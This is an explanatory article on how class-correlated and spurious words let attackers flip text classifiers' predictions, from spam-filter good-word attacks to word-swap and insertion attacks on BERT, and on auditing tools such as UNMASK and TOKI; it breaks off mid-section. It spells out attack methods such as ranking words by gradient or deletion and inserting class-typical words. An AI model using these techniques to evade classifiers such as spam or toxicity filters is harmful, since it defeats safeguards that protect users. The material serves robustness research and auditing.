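# Using class-correlated words to fool text classifiers, and defending against it

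## How a few words can mislead a text classifier

A text classifier is a program that sorts pieces of text into a fixed set of classes. A spam filter, for example, sorts email into spam and legitimate mail. Other classifiers flag abusive comments, route bug reports, or determine whether a product review is positive or negative (sentiment analysis). Most are built by supervised learning, in which people label a collection of texts with their classes and a training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Given a new, unlabelled text, the trained model typically returns a probability for each class, and the most probable class is its prediction.

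The training algorithm minimises a loss, a number that grows as predictions depart from the labels. The procedure includes no information about what the labels mean, so the classifier can come to rely on any word that helps lower the loss. "Excellent" appears more often in positive reviews because of its meaning, while "cable" might appear more often in negative ones only because the people who complained in that collection happened to have bought something with a cable. Both are class-correlated words, meaning that their presence makes one label more likely. The link between "cable" and complaints is also a spurious correlation, which holds in the data but is not a valid reason for the label.

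*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three origins of spurious links between words and labels. The label may change the text, as when a shop adds a stock apology to every one-star review. A hidden cause may produce both the label and the word, as when one supplier makes the faulty goods and also prints an odd brand name on them. The link may also arise because whoever assembled the data kept an unrepresentative selection. The researchers built links of each kind into three datasets and compared ordinary training with a method that discards links whose strength varies from one data source to the next. In all nine combinations of link type and dataset, ordinary training was more accurate on texts like the training data, by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points, but less accurate on texts where the link ran the other way, by 6.9 to 58.1 points.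 Spurious words improve accuracy as long as the test texts come from the same source as the training texts, so a good test score can hide a classifier's reliance on them.

A word can correlate with a label in the training data without a given model relying on it. MNLI is a large collection of sentence pairs, labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report in *UNMASK* that the odds of the "contradiction" label are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present. To test whether models rely on such surface patterns, they edited the patterns out of the texts and checked how the predictions changed. The language model BERT depended on nine of ten patterns, while RoBERTa, a related model, depended on only six. An auditor therefore has to test the model as well as count words in its training data.

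### Words as numbers, and what counts as an attack

The simplest classifiers give every word its own weight. Neural networks first turn each word into a word embedding, a list of numbers placed so that words used alike lie close together. The film-review classifier that Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, attacked had 128 numbers per word. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings u and v it is

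cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the two lists point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Words used in similar sentences can have similar embeddings even when their meanings differ. In GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, "expensive" lies close to "cheaper" and "inexpensive" (Tung, Cho and colleagues, 2024, *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers*). A program that replaces words with their nearest neighbours can therefore reverse the meaning of a text. Some attacks instead use "counter-fitted" embeddings, which move synonyms closer together and opposites further apart, so that the neighbours of "expensive" become "costly" and "overpriced".

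An adversarial example is a text altered so that the classifier errs although a human reader would keep the original label. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies such alterations as evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes the input to a finished model but leaves the training data and the model alone. NIST also sorts attacks by what the attacker knows. White-box access means full knowledge of the system, while black-box access means little or none beyond the ability to submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box access covers the range in between, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its parameters. For text, the practical advantage of white-box access is the gradient, which measures how much the output would change for a small change in each input number. One calculation then ranks all the words by influence. A tester with black-box access can get a similar ranking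 more slowly by deleting one word at a time and recording how the probability changes.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, a software library that reimplements 16 published attacks, break every text attack into four parts:

- The goal function decides whether the attack has succeeded. The goal may be any wrong label or one particular wrong label.
- The transformation generates candidate edits, for example by swapping a word for a neighbour in embedding space.
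- The constraints reject candidates that stray too far, such as a noun in place of a verb, or a sentence whose overall similarity to the original is too low.
- The search method chooses which candidates to try and in what order, often starting with the most influential word.

Their opening example is a BERT sentiment classifier that labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% probability. When "Spotless" replaced "Perfect", it labelled the sentence negative with 100% probability. This swap met the constraints, since any reader would still call the sentence positive. Papernot and colleagues had imposed hardly any constraints. They made their classifier mislabel all 2,000 of its training reviews by changing about 9 words in 71 on average, but one of their edits replaced the "I" in "I wouldn't rent this one" with "Excellent". The result is ungrammatical, and a reader would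 notice the tampering at once.

### Two levers in a linear model

Suppose a sentiment classifier adds up one weight per word to get a score s, then converts s into a probability with the formula P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). It labels a review positive when s is above zero. In the review "The fan works, it is quiet, and it came with a cable", the weights are +1.2 for "works", +0.5 for "quiet", −1.4 for "cable", and zero for every other word.

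| Version | Score | P(positive) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.2 + 0.5 − 1.4 = +0.3 | 0.57 | positive |
| "works" becomes "runs" (+0.4) | 0.4 + 0.5 − 1.4 = −0.5 | 0.38 | negative |
| "and a warranty" added at the end ("warranty": −0.8) | 1.2 + 0.5 − 1.4 − 0.8 = −0.5 | 0.38 | negative |

The swap weakens a valid clue. "Runs" means much the same as "works" when describing the fan, but the classifier gives it a third of the weight because of how the words happened to be used in the training reviews. The insertion leaves the valid clues in place and adds a spurious one, since a warranty in the box doesn't indicate an unhappy customer. An attacker can make either change or both.

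The number of words an attacker needs depends on the starting margin. If the original review had scored +3, a probability of about 0.95, the attacker would have needed four words with as much weight as "warranty" to bring it below zero. An attacker can make the same kinds of edits against a neural network, but there a word's contribution also depends on the words around it. The effects of several edits therefore do not simply add up, and a tester has to run the model again after each one.

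### A robust prediction for bad reasons

Tung and colleagues found this kind of dependence in a BERT classifier of Amazon reviews, and used it to motivate TOKI, an automatic check of whether predictions rest on relevant words. The classifier had correctly labelled one review negative with high confidence. The researchers applied LIME, which scores how much each word contributed to a prediction, and found "back", "the", "anything" and "through" among the most important words. When they deleted some of these words, the prediction changed to positive, although the review still contained "too slow", "rough patch" and "give up". They also took a positive review that the model had classified correctly for sensible reasons, and flipped its prediction to negative by inserting "back", "through" and "anything" without altering the review's sense.

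Ordinary attacks did not expose the problem. Tung and colleagues ran TextAttack on the negative review, and also made a version by hand in which they replaced ten influential words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. The prediction stayed "negative" every time, even though some of the handmade swaps were crude ("slow" became "obtuse", "I" became "me"). The substitutes for the little words may have carried much the same weight as the originals, but we can't tell from this experiment. The prediction passed a test of robustness, the ability to keep a prediction when edits leave a human's judgement unchanged, even though it rested on words with no bearing on sentiment.

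Tung and colleagues call a prediction trustworthy if it is correct and its reasoning is plausible. For text, they take plausible reasoning to mean that the words contributing most to the prediction are related in meaning to the predicted class. "Related" is deliberately broad. It covers words that are not similar, such as "desk" and "chair", and even opposites, such as "hot" and "cold". The term applies to single predictions, so the same model can make both trustworthy and untrustworthy ones, and the test does not apply to wrong predictions. A trustworthiness vulnerability is a classifier's reliance on words unrelated to the class, which somebody can use to change its predictions.

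Trustworthy predictions can be fragile too. The classifier labeled the fan review "positive" because of "works" and "quiet", which are fair reasons, but swapping in one near-synonym changed the label. So an auditor who checks only trustworthiness or only robustness will miss failures of the other.

In the Amazon case, synonym swaps, the most common kind of robustness test, failed to find the fault. This doesn't support Tung and colleagues' broader conclusion that robustness testing cannot find such faults. Their own definition of robustness also covers deleting "back" or inserting "through", because these edits leave the human label unchanged. Those edits did change the predictions, so a robustness test that included them would have caught the fault. The case also consists of only a handful of reviews, chosen to illustrate a point, so it doesn't show how often such predictions occur.

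### From spam filters to neural networks

Long before neural networks took over text classification, spammers were adding words to their messages that filters had learned to associate with legitimate email. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many words this took. They trained two common types of filter, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on 500,000 Hotmail messages that users had labelled. Each filter amounts to a list of word weights and a threshold, like the fan example. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers already used them. But with words frequent in ordinary English and rare in spam, an attacker could get half of the blocked spam past the naive Bayes filter by adding about 112 words, and past the maximum entropy filter by adding 149, without sending any test messages. An attacker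 who could send test messages and see how they were classified needed only 29 words for naive Bayes and 9 for maximum entropy, but finding them took more than 60,000 queries. The maximum entropy filter was more accurate, missing 31% less spam, but fewer words were needed to fool it in these query-based attacks because its largest weights were larger. The only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective was to retrain the filter frequently, so that it soon stopped treating overused words as signs of legitimate email.

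In 2017 two groups used class-typical words to fool neural networks, which Papernot and colleagues had fooled a year earlier by following gradients alone. Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, attacked a classifier that sorted encyclopedia-style descriptions into 14 classes. For each class, they collected the phrases that most often had the largest gradients in its training texts. The top phrase for "Building" was "historic". Inserting that one word into a description of the Uganda Securities Exchange changed the classifier's answer from "Company", with 99.7% confidence, to "Building", with 88.6%. They could also find about 80% of the same phrases without gradients, by blanking out words one at a time with black-box access. Twenty-three students classified the altered texts as accurately as untouched ones (94.8% against 94.2%) and located only 12 of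 594 changes. But people still had to compose the edits, which took about 15 minutes per text, and some edits added invented facts, such as that a light aircraft appeared in a romantic film.

Samanta and Mehta (2017), in *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples*, automated the editing. Their program went through a film review's words in order of influence, removing, replacing or adding words until the label changed. Its candidates included synonyms, typos that are themselves valid words, and genre keywords, which indicate the review's own sentiment within its genre but the opposite sentiment across all films. For example, "hilarious" is praise in a comedy review but criticism in a horror review. Accuracy on the test reviews fell from 74.53% to 32.55% with the genre keywords and to 57.31% without them, so most of the drop depended on these class-typical words. Some of the drop was not legitimate,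 because some edits changed the meaning of the review. In one printed example, a vampire film that was "a real winner" becomes "a real whiner", and a classifier that changes its label after that edit has arguably classified the sentence correctly.

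## Measuring which words are tied to a class, and deciding which ties are spurious

An auditor can begin by counting how often each word appears in the training texts of each class, which doesn't require running the classifier. Several formulas turn these counts into a score, and they can rank the same words in opposite orders. These scores describe only the data, whereas TOKI's score averages how much each word contributed to the model's predictions of a class.

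### Four scores from the same counts

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a word w and a class c occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c)) ] = log₂ [ p(c | w) / p(c) ].

Here p(w, c) is the share of all texts that contain w and belong to c, and p(c | w) is the share of the texts containing w that belong to c. A PMI of 0 means there is no link between the word and the class. A PMI of 1 bit means the class is twice as common among texts with the word as it is overall.

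Local mutual information (LMI) multiplies PMI by the share of texts in which the word and the class occur together:

LMI(w, c) = p(w, c) × log₂ [ p(c | w) / p(c) ].

*Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) used LMI to find phrases tied to a class in a fact-checking dataset, because p(c | w) alone favours rare phrases. Most of the top phrases for false claims were strong negations, which annotators had introduced when altering the original claims to make them false. A classifier given the claims without the evidence labelled 57.3% of them correctly, compared with 33.3% for always guessing the same label.

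The log-frequency ratio compares the word's frequency in the two classes directly:

LR(w) = ln [ p(w | negative) / p(w | positive) ].

The score is positive for words typical of negative texts and negative for words typical of positive texts. Apart from the base of the logarithm, it equals the word's PMI with the negative class minus its PMI with the positive class.

The fourth score is a significance test, which Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed for this purpose:

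z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n ).

n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that carry the label, and p₀ is the share we would expect if the word and the label were not linked. The result is the gap between the two shares, measured in standard errors.

For example, in a set of 10,000 reviews, half of them negative, a word might occur in 200 reviews, 150 of them negative. Its negative share is 0.75 instead of 0.5, so its PMI is log₂ 1.5 = 0.585 bits. Multiplying the PMI by 150/10,000 gives an LMI of 0.0088. The log ratio is ln(150/50) = 1.10, and z is 0.25 / √(0.25/200) = 7.1. The table compares this word with a very rare one and a very common one.

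| Score | 200 reviews, 150 negative | 4 reviews, all negative | 4,000 reviews, 2,200 negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMI (bits) | 0.585 | 1 | 0.138 |
| LMI | 0.0088 | 0.0004 | 0.0303 |
| Log ratio | 1.10 | infinite | 0.20 |
| z | 7.1 | 2 | 6.3 |

PMI and the log ratio rank the rare word first, based on very little evidence. If a word with no link to either class appears in four reviews, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all four are negative. Among 1,000 such words, about 60 would appear only in negative reviews by chance.

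Researchers who use PMI therefore add safeguards. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) smoothed the counts by adding 100 to each. In the example, this cuts the PMI of the 200-review word to 0.32 and the rare word's to 0.03, which reverses their order. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021), a study of clinical sentence pairs, dropped words that occurred fewer than five times and added 50 to the remaining counts. Researchers choose these constants by judgement, and the ranking depends on them.

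LMI leans the opposite way and ranks the common word first, even though 45% of the reviews containing it are positive. This makes LMI useful for finding words that affect many texts, and is why Xu, Broda and colleagues (*Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, 2022) preferred it to PMI for choosing trigger words from an unbalanced dataset.

For an audit, z is the best first filter because it reflects both the strength of the link and the number of examples. The significance threshold needs correcting, since an auditor tests every word in the vocabulary. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI, an older dataset of the same kind as MNLI. At the usual 1% significance level, about 280 of them would have passed by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which here raises the required z from 2.3 to about 5. At that threshold, a word that appears in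 200 reviews passes only if at least 67.5% of those reviews are negative, while a word in 4,000 reviews needs only 53.9%. A word that occurs fewer than 25 times cannot pass.

When the classes are unequal, p₀ has to be the label's actual share. *CKBP v2* (Fang, Do and colleagues, 2023) did this for a set of commonsense statements of which only about a fifth were plausible, and found 83 significant words out of 3,852. Counting texts is also safer than counting occurrences. Gardner and colleagues counted every occurrence, but a word repeated within one text always has the same label, so the repeats inflate n without adding evidence. Because z measures how certain a link is rather than how strong, an auditor can use it to discard links that could easily be chance, then sort the remaining words by log ratio.

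The test picks up far more words than PMI does. In SNLI, the words most significantly tied to the "neutral" label (neither following nor contradicting) were "for" and "to". For "entailment" (following), the top word was "there". To check whether models had learned these links, Gardner and colleagues fed single words to a model trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. The average probability of the label was higher for the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For another model, trained on a dataset about a hundredth the size, the difference was only 2.2 points. One-word inputs are unnatural, as the researchers acknowledge, so the figures may not carry over to whole sentences.

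### Should any single word predict the label?

A high z shows that a link exists in the data, but researchers disagree about when such a link is spurious. Gardner and colleagues take the strictest view, that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single word carries information about the label, so that with two classes p(y | w) = 0.5 for every word. They argue that understanding language is such a task, because context can reverse the effect of any word. For example, "amazing" also occurs in sarcastic and negated sentences, so a competent reader does not choose a label from that word alone.

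They attribute these correlations to biased sampling. Imagine someone drawing texts from a perfectly balanced source. Whenever a positive text contains w, they discard it with probability r and draw again. All the negative texts containing w survive, but only a share 1 − r of the positive ones does, so

p(negative | w) = ½ / (½ + ½(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

This is 0.5 when r is 0 and rises to 1 as r rises to 1. The word that appears in 200 reviews has a share of 0.75, which corresponds to discarding two thirds of the positive texts that contain it. Collecting more data in the same way does not help, because the share stays the same while z grows with the square root of n. Even at r = 0.1, where the share is only 0.526, a word would pass the corrected threshold after about 8,900 occurrences. Gardner and colleagues claim that rejecting texts approximates the outcome of many human biases, not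 that people really build datasets this way.

They also concede that relying on "amazing" is useful if the goal is to classify reviews accurately. Their definition is for datasets meant to test whether a machine understands language. An auditor who applied it to a working review classifier would flag most of the words that make the classifier work.

The main alternative is to judge a tie causally, by whether changing the word would change the label. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to test whether a classifier's predictions change as the label would. An invariance test changes something that should not matter, such as a name, and checks that the prediction stays the same. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that should flip the label and checks that the prediction flips too.

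*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) compares the two views in a toy language where every sentence has a subject, a linking verb and an adjective, as in "the pizza was great". If reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi, "pizza" predicts a positive label, but replacing it with "sushi" never changes the sentiment. The link between "pizza" and the positive label is spurious under both views.

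They differ on negation. Suppose writers negate the verb in 10% of positive sentences ("wasn't bad") and 30% of negative ones ("wasn't great"). Then 75% of the negated sentences are negative, and 75% of the sentences with a positive adjective are positive. Negation therefore has a PMI of 0.585 bits with the negative class, and positive adjectives have the same PMI with the positive class, even though the data collection was fair and changing either the negation or the adjective flips the label. Eisenstein shows that both correlations disappear only if writers negate exactly half the sentences in each class. Real language has many more constructions, so a dataset in which no word predicts the label would be extremely rare.

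The distinction matters because word and topic frequencies vary more between settings than meanings do. Reviewers in another setting could easily dislike pizza, but they are unlikely to use "amazing" as criticism. Eisenstein concludes that correlation is necessary but not sufficient for a link to be spurious, and that someone who knows the task has to judge which correlations are spurious.

The invariance test still treats "not" and "great" alike, though "great" expresses sentiment and "not" only reverses it. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate such cases with two probabilities:

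- The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the word, among texts that have both the word and the label.
- The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the word would produce the label, among texts that have neither.

They define a word's spuriousness as 1 − PS. By this definition, almost every word is somewhat spurious, because context can override nearly any word, so they suggest treating words with high PS as not spurious. Of the remaining words, those with low PN are irrelevant and those with high PN are necessary. A model should rely on necessary words, and errs only if it ignores the words they combine with. This is their reply to Gardner and colleagues, whose definition treats any reliance on a single word as a fault. Estimating the two probabilities is expensive because someone has to label the altered texts.

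### What balancing can and cannot remove

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing the data until each word occurs equally often with each label removes too few spurious correlations. Such balancing would be the natural remedy if every single-word correlation were spurious. Their toy training set has two positive texts, "very good" and "not bad", and two negative ones, "very bad" and "not good". Each word occurs once in each class, so all four scores are zero for every word. A model can still memorise the pairs, label all four texts correctly, and then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs too would mean adding each one again with the opposite label, which would leave nothing to learn. They leave open whether a useful level of balancing exists between these two extremes for real datasets.

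They also doubt that full balance is desirable, because readers need default meanings when the context is incomplete. But defaults can mislead. One of their test sentences, "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", could come from a delighted or a disappointed reviewer. A RoBERTa model trained on film reviews labelled it positive with 99.99% confidence, and three explanation methods each ranked "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words. Schwartz and Stanovsky would let a model decline to answer in such cases, and would collect more training texts with negation and sarcasm. They do want to remove defaults that are social stereotypes.

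Balancing works better for some links than for others. Joshi and colleagues compared an irrelevant clue, "!!" added to some MNLI sentence pairs, with word overlap, the share of words in the second sentence that also appear in the first. For each feature, they split the pairs into two groups, made all labels equally common within each group, then trained a model on one group and tested it on the other. Performance varied little between pairs with and without "!!". But a model trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, even though overlap did not predict the label in its training data. High- and low-overlap pairs call for different skills. For example, recognising that someone who lives in northern Canada lives in a cold place takes world knowledge, which high-overlap pairs rarely require. In another experiment, the model also lost much of its accuracy on the hardest pairs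 when overlap was erased from its internal representation, while erasing "!!" reduced accuracy only slightly.

The choice of test texts also affects how serious a fault appears. RoBERTa-large correctly labelled 93.6% of high-overlap pairs without entailment from MNLI, but only 56.2% of those from HANS, a set of deliberately difficult pairs. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, so some of the gap may be due to unfamiliar grammar rather than reliance on overlap.

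### "Excellent", a director's name and "not"

The table applies each view to three kinds of word that might correlate with the label in film reviews.

| View | "excellent" | A director's name | "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardner and colleagues | spurious | spurious | spurious |
| Eisenstein, on invariance | valid | spurious | valid |
| Joshi and colleagues | sound if usually sufficient | irrelevant | necessary but not sufficient |
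| Schwartz and Stanovsky | useful default | default at best | learn it in varied contexts |

The director's name is the easiest tie to call spurious. A celebrated director's films do tend to get good reviews, so the name could serve as a default. But the label records what the reviewer thought of one film, and a classifier that relies on the name will tend to misclassify reviews of the director's failures.

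"Excellent" is a valid reason for a positive label, so an audit for spurious links should not flag it, even if its z is very large. But a classifier that always treats the word as praise will misclassify "an excellent cure for insomnia," which is an insult.

Whether the tie between "not" and negative sentiment is spurious depends on the length of the text. Removing one "not" usually reverses the sentiment of a five-word sentence but seldom changes the overall label of a 200-word review, so a correlation in long reviews may mostly reflect how unhappy people write. An auditor should therefore judge the word on texts like those the classifier receives.

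The auditor can replace a high-scoring word with others of the same kind and ask whether readers would change the label. If they would keep it, as with "cable" or a director's name, the link is spurious and the classifier should pass an invariance test. If they would change it, the word is a legitimate clue, and the test texts should include contexts that reverse its meaning, such as "not bad".

### Automating the search with UNMASK

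Ravuru and Srivastava automated both the search for suspicious patterns and the check on whether a model uses them. Their system, UNMASK, gives GPT-4o 5,000 training texts in batches of 40, without labels, and GPT-4o proposes up to five superficial patterns per batch. It writes each pattern as a short Python rule that returns true or false for any text, so a pattern can cover word combinations, sentence length or overlap as well as single words. On MNLI this produced 625 candidates, which fell to 172 after the system repaired faulty rules and merged duplicates.

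Next, UNMASK tests whether each pattern is associated with a label. The odds of the label must be at least 1.5 times as high when the pattern is present, and the association must be significant both in 70% of the sample and in the 30% held back. UNMASK uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected proportion of false findings, instead of Bonferroni's correction, which limits the chance of even one. It then keeps the ten patterns that score best on strength, frequency and precision.

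The last stage tests whether the classifier uses each pattern. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The Python rule confirms that the pattern is gone, and a different language model, Qwen3-32B, labels the rewritten text without being given the intended label. UNMASK counts a pattern as used if removing it lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a significance level of 1%. The table shows five of the ten MNLI patterns.

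| Pattern | Linked label | Odds ratio | Share of that label's pairs | Drop on BERT (points) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | entailment | 3.49 | 88.5% | 15.0 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Negation word in second sentence | contradiction | 2.86 | 31.6% | 7.9 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | neutral | 3.26 | 9.1% | 11.1 | BERT, RoBERTa |
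| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in first, "no" or "none" in second | contradiction | 5.39 | 4.2% | 6.8 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in first, "never", "none" or "no" in second | contradiction | 10.01 | 1.0% | 7.4 | neither |

Ravuru and Srivastava quote an odds ratio of 2.86 for "never", but in their detailed results that figure is for the whole negation rule, which covers 21 words.

They take the last row as evidence that a strong link in the data need not affect the model. This evidence is weak, because the test had only 27 usable rewrites and, by their own calculation, a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. The row above it is better evidence, because RoBERTa's predictions showed no sign of a shift across 78 rewrites (p = 0.91), although the odds ratio was above 5.

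A human reviewer checked 100 of the rewrites and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 had lost the pattern. A full run on MNLI cost under $10 in language model fees.

On film reviews, the system found only sentiment words, including a rule for "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful" with an odds ratio of 5.26. It counted none of the 13 patterns it could test on BERT as used by the model, and the average drops were below 1 point. This suggests that BERT was not tied to those particular words, though the result comes from a single training run on each of two datasets. BERT may still respond to "excellent", because a rewrite that keeps a review positive has to express the praise in some other way, and a classifier that responds to praise in general will give the same answer.

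On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, both models were judged to use all ten patterns. Six of the patterns contained names of religious, racial or other identity groups, and removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 to 52 points. Ranking single words by PMI would have missed these patterns, because the top ten words were all insults. When Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT's final layer on data balanced for the patterns, its lowest accuracy on any combination of identity group and label rose from 59.0% to 71.8%. Balancing for the PMI words instead raised it to 64.8%. With another repair method, the PMI words did better, reaching 69.3% against 66.0% for the patterns.

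The largest drop on CivilComments, 66.8 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". An insult is a valid reason to call a comment toxic, yet UNMASK listed insults as a spurious pattern that the model relies on. The system also removes several patterns from a text at once, so each drop is an upper limit on what one pattern contributes. Its output is best treated as a list of clues that the classifier may depend on, and the auditor still has to remove the legitimate ones.

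## Checking automatically whether a prediction rests on relevant words

UNMASK tests whether a classifier relies on a pattern across a whole set of texts, but an auditor may also need to know whether a single prediction rests on relevant words. Usually, an explanation method lists the words that contributed most to the prediction, and a person judges whether they are related to the class. TOKI automates this judgment. Tung and colleagues call it a trustworthiness oracle, because software testers use "oracle" to mean a procedure that decides whether an output is acceptable. TOKI checks only the words that the explanation method lists, so its verdict will be misleading if the explanation is.

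### Three explanation methods

Tung and colleagues ran TOKI with three explanation methods. Each method gives a word an importance score, usually positive if the word pushed the classifier towards its prediction and negative if it pushed it away.

Word omission deletes one word at a time and records how far the probability of the predicted class c falls:

s(w) = P(c | text) − P(c | text without w).

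Checking a 100-word text takes 101 runs of the classifier. The method can overlook words that duplicate each other. If a review contains both "excellent" and "superb", deleting either one may change the classifier's output little because the other remains.

LIME hides several words at a time, so it also sees what happens when both are missing:

1. It makes many copies of the text and hides a random selection of words in each.
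2. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of the predicted class.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that are closer to the original.
4. It fits a linear model that predicts the probability from which words are present. The weights of this model are the importance scores.

In the last step, LIME chooses the scores s₁, s₂, … and a constant b to minimise

Σ π(z) [ f(z) − b − Σᵢ sᵢzᵢ ]².

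The outer sum runs over the copies z. For each copy, f(z) is the classifier's probability, π(z) is the weight from step 3, and zᵢ is 1 if word i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. Tung and colleagues used 5,000 copies per text.

The gradient method needs white-box access but only one calculation. It gives one gradient for each number in a word's embedding, so 768 per word in the standard version of BERT, and the tester has to condense these into one score. The tester can average them, take their L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares), or use gradient times input, which multiplies each gradient by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the results. The L2 norm is never negative, so it shows how much a word matters but not in which direction it pushes the prediction.

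The table compares the three methods on the review "The fan works, it is quiet, and it came with a cable", using the linear classifier with weights of +1.2, +0.5 and −1.4. For the LIME column, we give all eight combinations of the three words equal weight. The gradient column shows each classifier weight multiplied by P(1 − P), the slope of the probability curve at the original text.

| Word | Omission | LIME | Gradient |
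|---|---|---|---|
| works | +0.29 | +0.26 | +0.29 |
| quiet | +0.12 | +0.10 | +0.12 |
| cable | −0.27 | −0.31 | −0.34 |

Even here, the word with the largest effect depends on the method. It is "works" by omission and "cable" by the other two. In neural networks the differences can be much larger. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) explains one BERT sentiment prediction in four ways. The word "eastwood" scored highest of any word by gradient length, lowest by LIME and by gradient times input, and in the middle by integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank text to the real one. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on actors' names could have found evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

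### How TOKI reaches a verdict

TOKI starts by building a list of keywords for each class, which it does once per classifier.

1. For each class c, it explains the training texts that the classifier f correctly assigned to that class. Writing e(f, x) for the explanation of text x, this gives the set E_c = { e(f, x) : x has true class c and f(x) = c }. Each explanation is a short list of top words with their scores.
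2. It pools these words and averages each word's score over the n explanations that include it: s̄(w) = (1/n) Σ s(w, x). The result is TOKI's measure of how strongly the word is tied to the class in the classifier's behaviour.
3. It sorts the pool into clusters of words with similar embeddings. Hierarchical clustering produces a tree in which similar words join early, and TOKI cuts the tree at a distance of 0.3.
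4. It averages the embeddings in each cluster and compares the result with the embedding of the class name. If the cosine similarity reaches a threshold θ, every word in the cluster becomes a keyword. All other words in the pool are non-keywords.

Clustering adds keywords that are only indirectly related to the class name. A word whose own similarity to "negative" is below θ can still become a keyword if it belongs to a cluster of plainly negative words.

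To judge a new prediction, TOKI explains it and finds the most similar pool word for each word in the explanation. It sets r(w) to 1 if that nearest word is a keyword and to 0 otherwise, then adds up the importance of the related and unrelated words:

I_related = Σ s(w) r(w), and I_unrelated = Σ s(w) (1 − r(w)).

TOKI labels a prediction trustworthy if I_related ≥ I_unrelated. Suppose the explanation of a negative prediction gives "slow" a score of 0.15, "back" 0.12 and "through" 0.08. If only "slow" matches a keyword, I_related is 0.15 and I_unrelated is 0.20, so TOKI labels the prediction untrustworthy.

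Tung and colleagues set the threshold θ separately, using about 64,000 word pairs. They took the 1,000 most common English words in WordNet and looked up their single-word synonyms in the Merriam-Webster dictionary, which gave about 32,000 related pairs. They added 32,000 random pairs as unrelated ones. A binary search then adjusted θ until precision and recall were balanced for both kinds of pair. This method uses synonyms to represent all related words, although the definition of a trustworthy prediction also covers looser relations, such as "desk" and "chair". A threshold fitted to synonyms may be too strict for these, and the clustering would then have to compensate.

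Each kind of embedding needs its own threshold. TOKI uses six embeddings: NNLM, GloVe, Swivel, FastText, the Universal Sentence Encoder and BERT. It combines their results by voting, both to choose the keywords and to reach the final verdict, so that a quirk of one embedding has less influence.

The procedure misses some problems even with a vote. Opposites count as related and often have similar embeddings, so "terrible" could become a keyword for the class "positive". A classifier that labelled a review positive because of "terrible" might pass. Also, a spurious word counts against a prediction only if the word supports that prediction. In the fan review, LIME gives the related words a total weight of 0.36 and "cable" a weight of −0.31, so the prediction passes easily, although "cable" nearly changed it.

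A word can also be related to a class without being a valid reason for it. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026), which used importance scores to choose which words to alter in test texts, found that models relied too heavily on named entities and topical keywords. TOKI has a fair chance of flagging the names but would tend to accept the topical keywords as relevant. In hate-speech detection, the names of religious or racial groups may well lie close to "hate" in embeddings learned from ordinary text. Ravuru and Srivastava found that their toxicity classifiers depended on these names. Tung and colleagues acknowledge that embeddings can be biased and propose the six-way vote as a remedy, but embeddings learned from similar texts may share the same bias.

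### The benchmark and its labels

Cho, Cousins-Baxter and colleagues (2024) introduced a predecessor of TOKI, called TOWER, in *Automated Trustworthiness Testing for Machine Learning Classifiers*. Like TOKI, it used word embeddings to compare explanations with classes. They tuned it on about 1,600 models, using noise in the training data as a stand-in for untrustworthiness, and its verdicts tracked that noise. But on 328 explanations that people had labelled, 21 of them as untrustworthy, TOWER found only about half of the untrustworthy ones, and 86% of its warnings were false alarms.

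Tung and colleagues therefore tested TOKI against human judgements from the start. Few suitable datasets existed, so they converted three and collected another:

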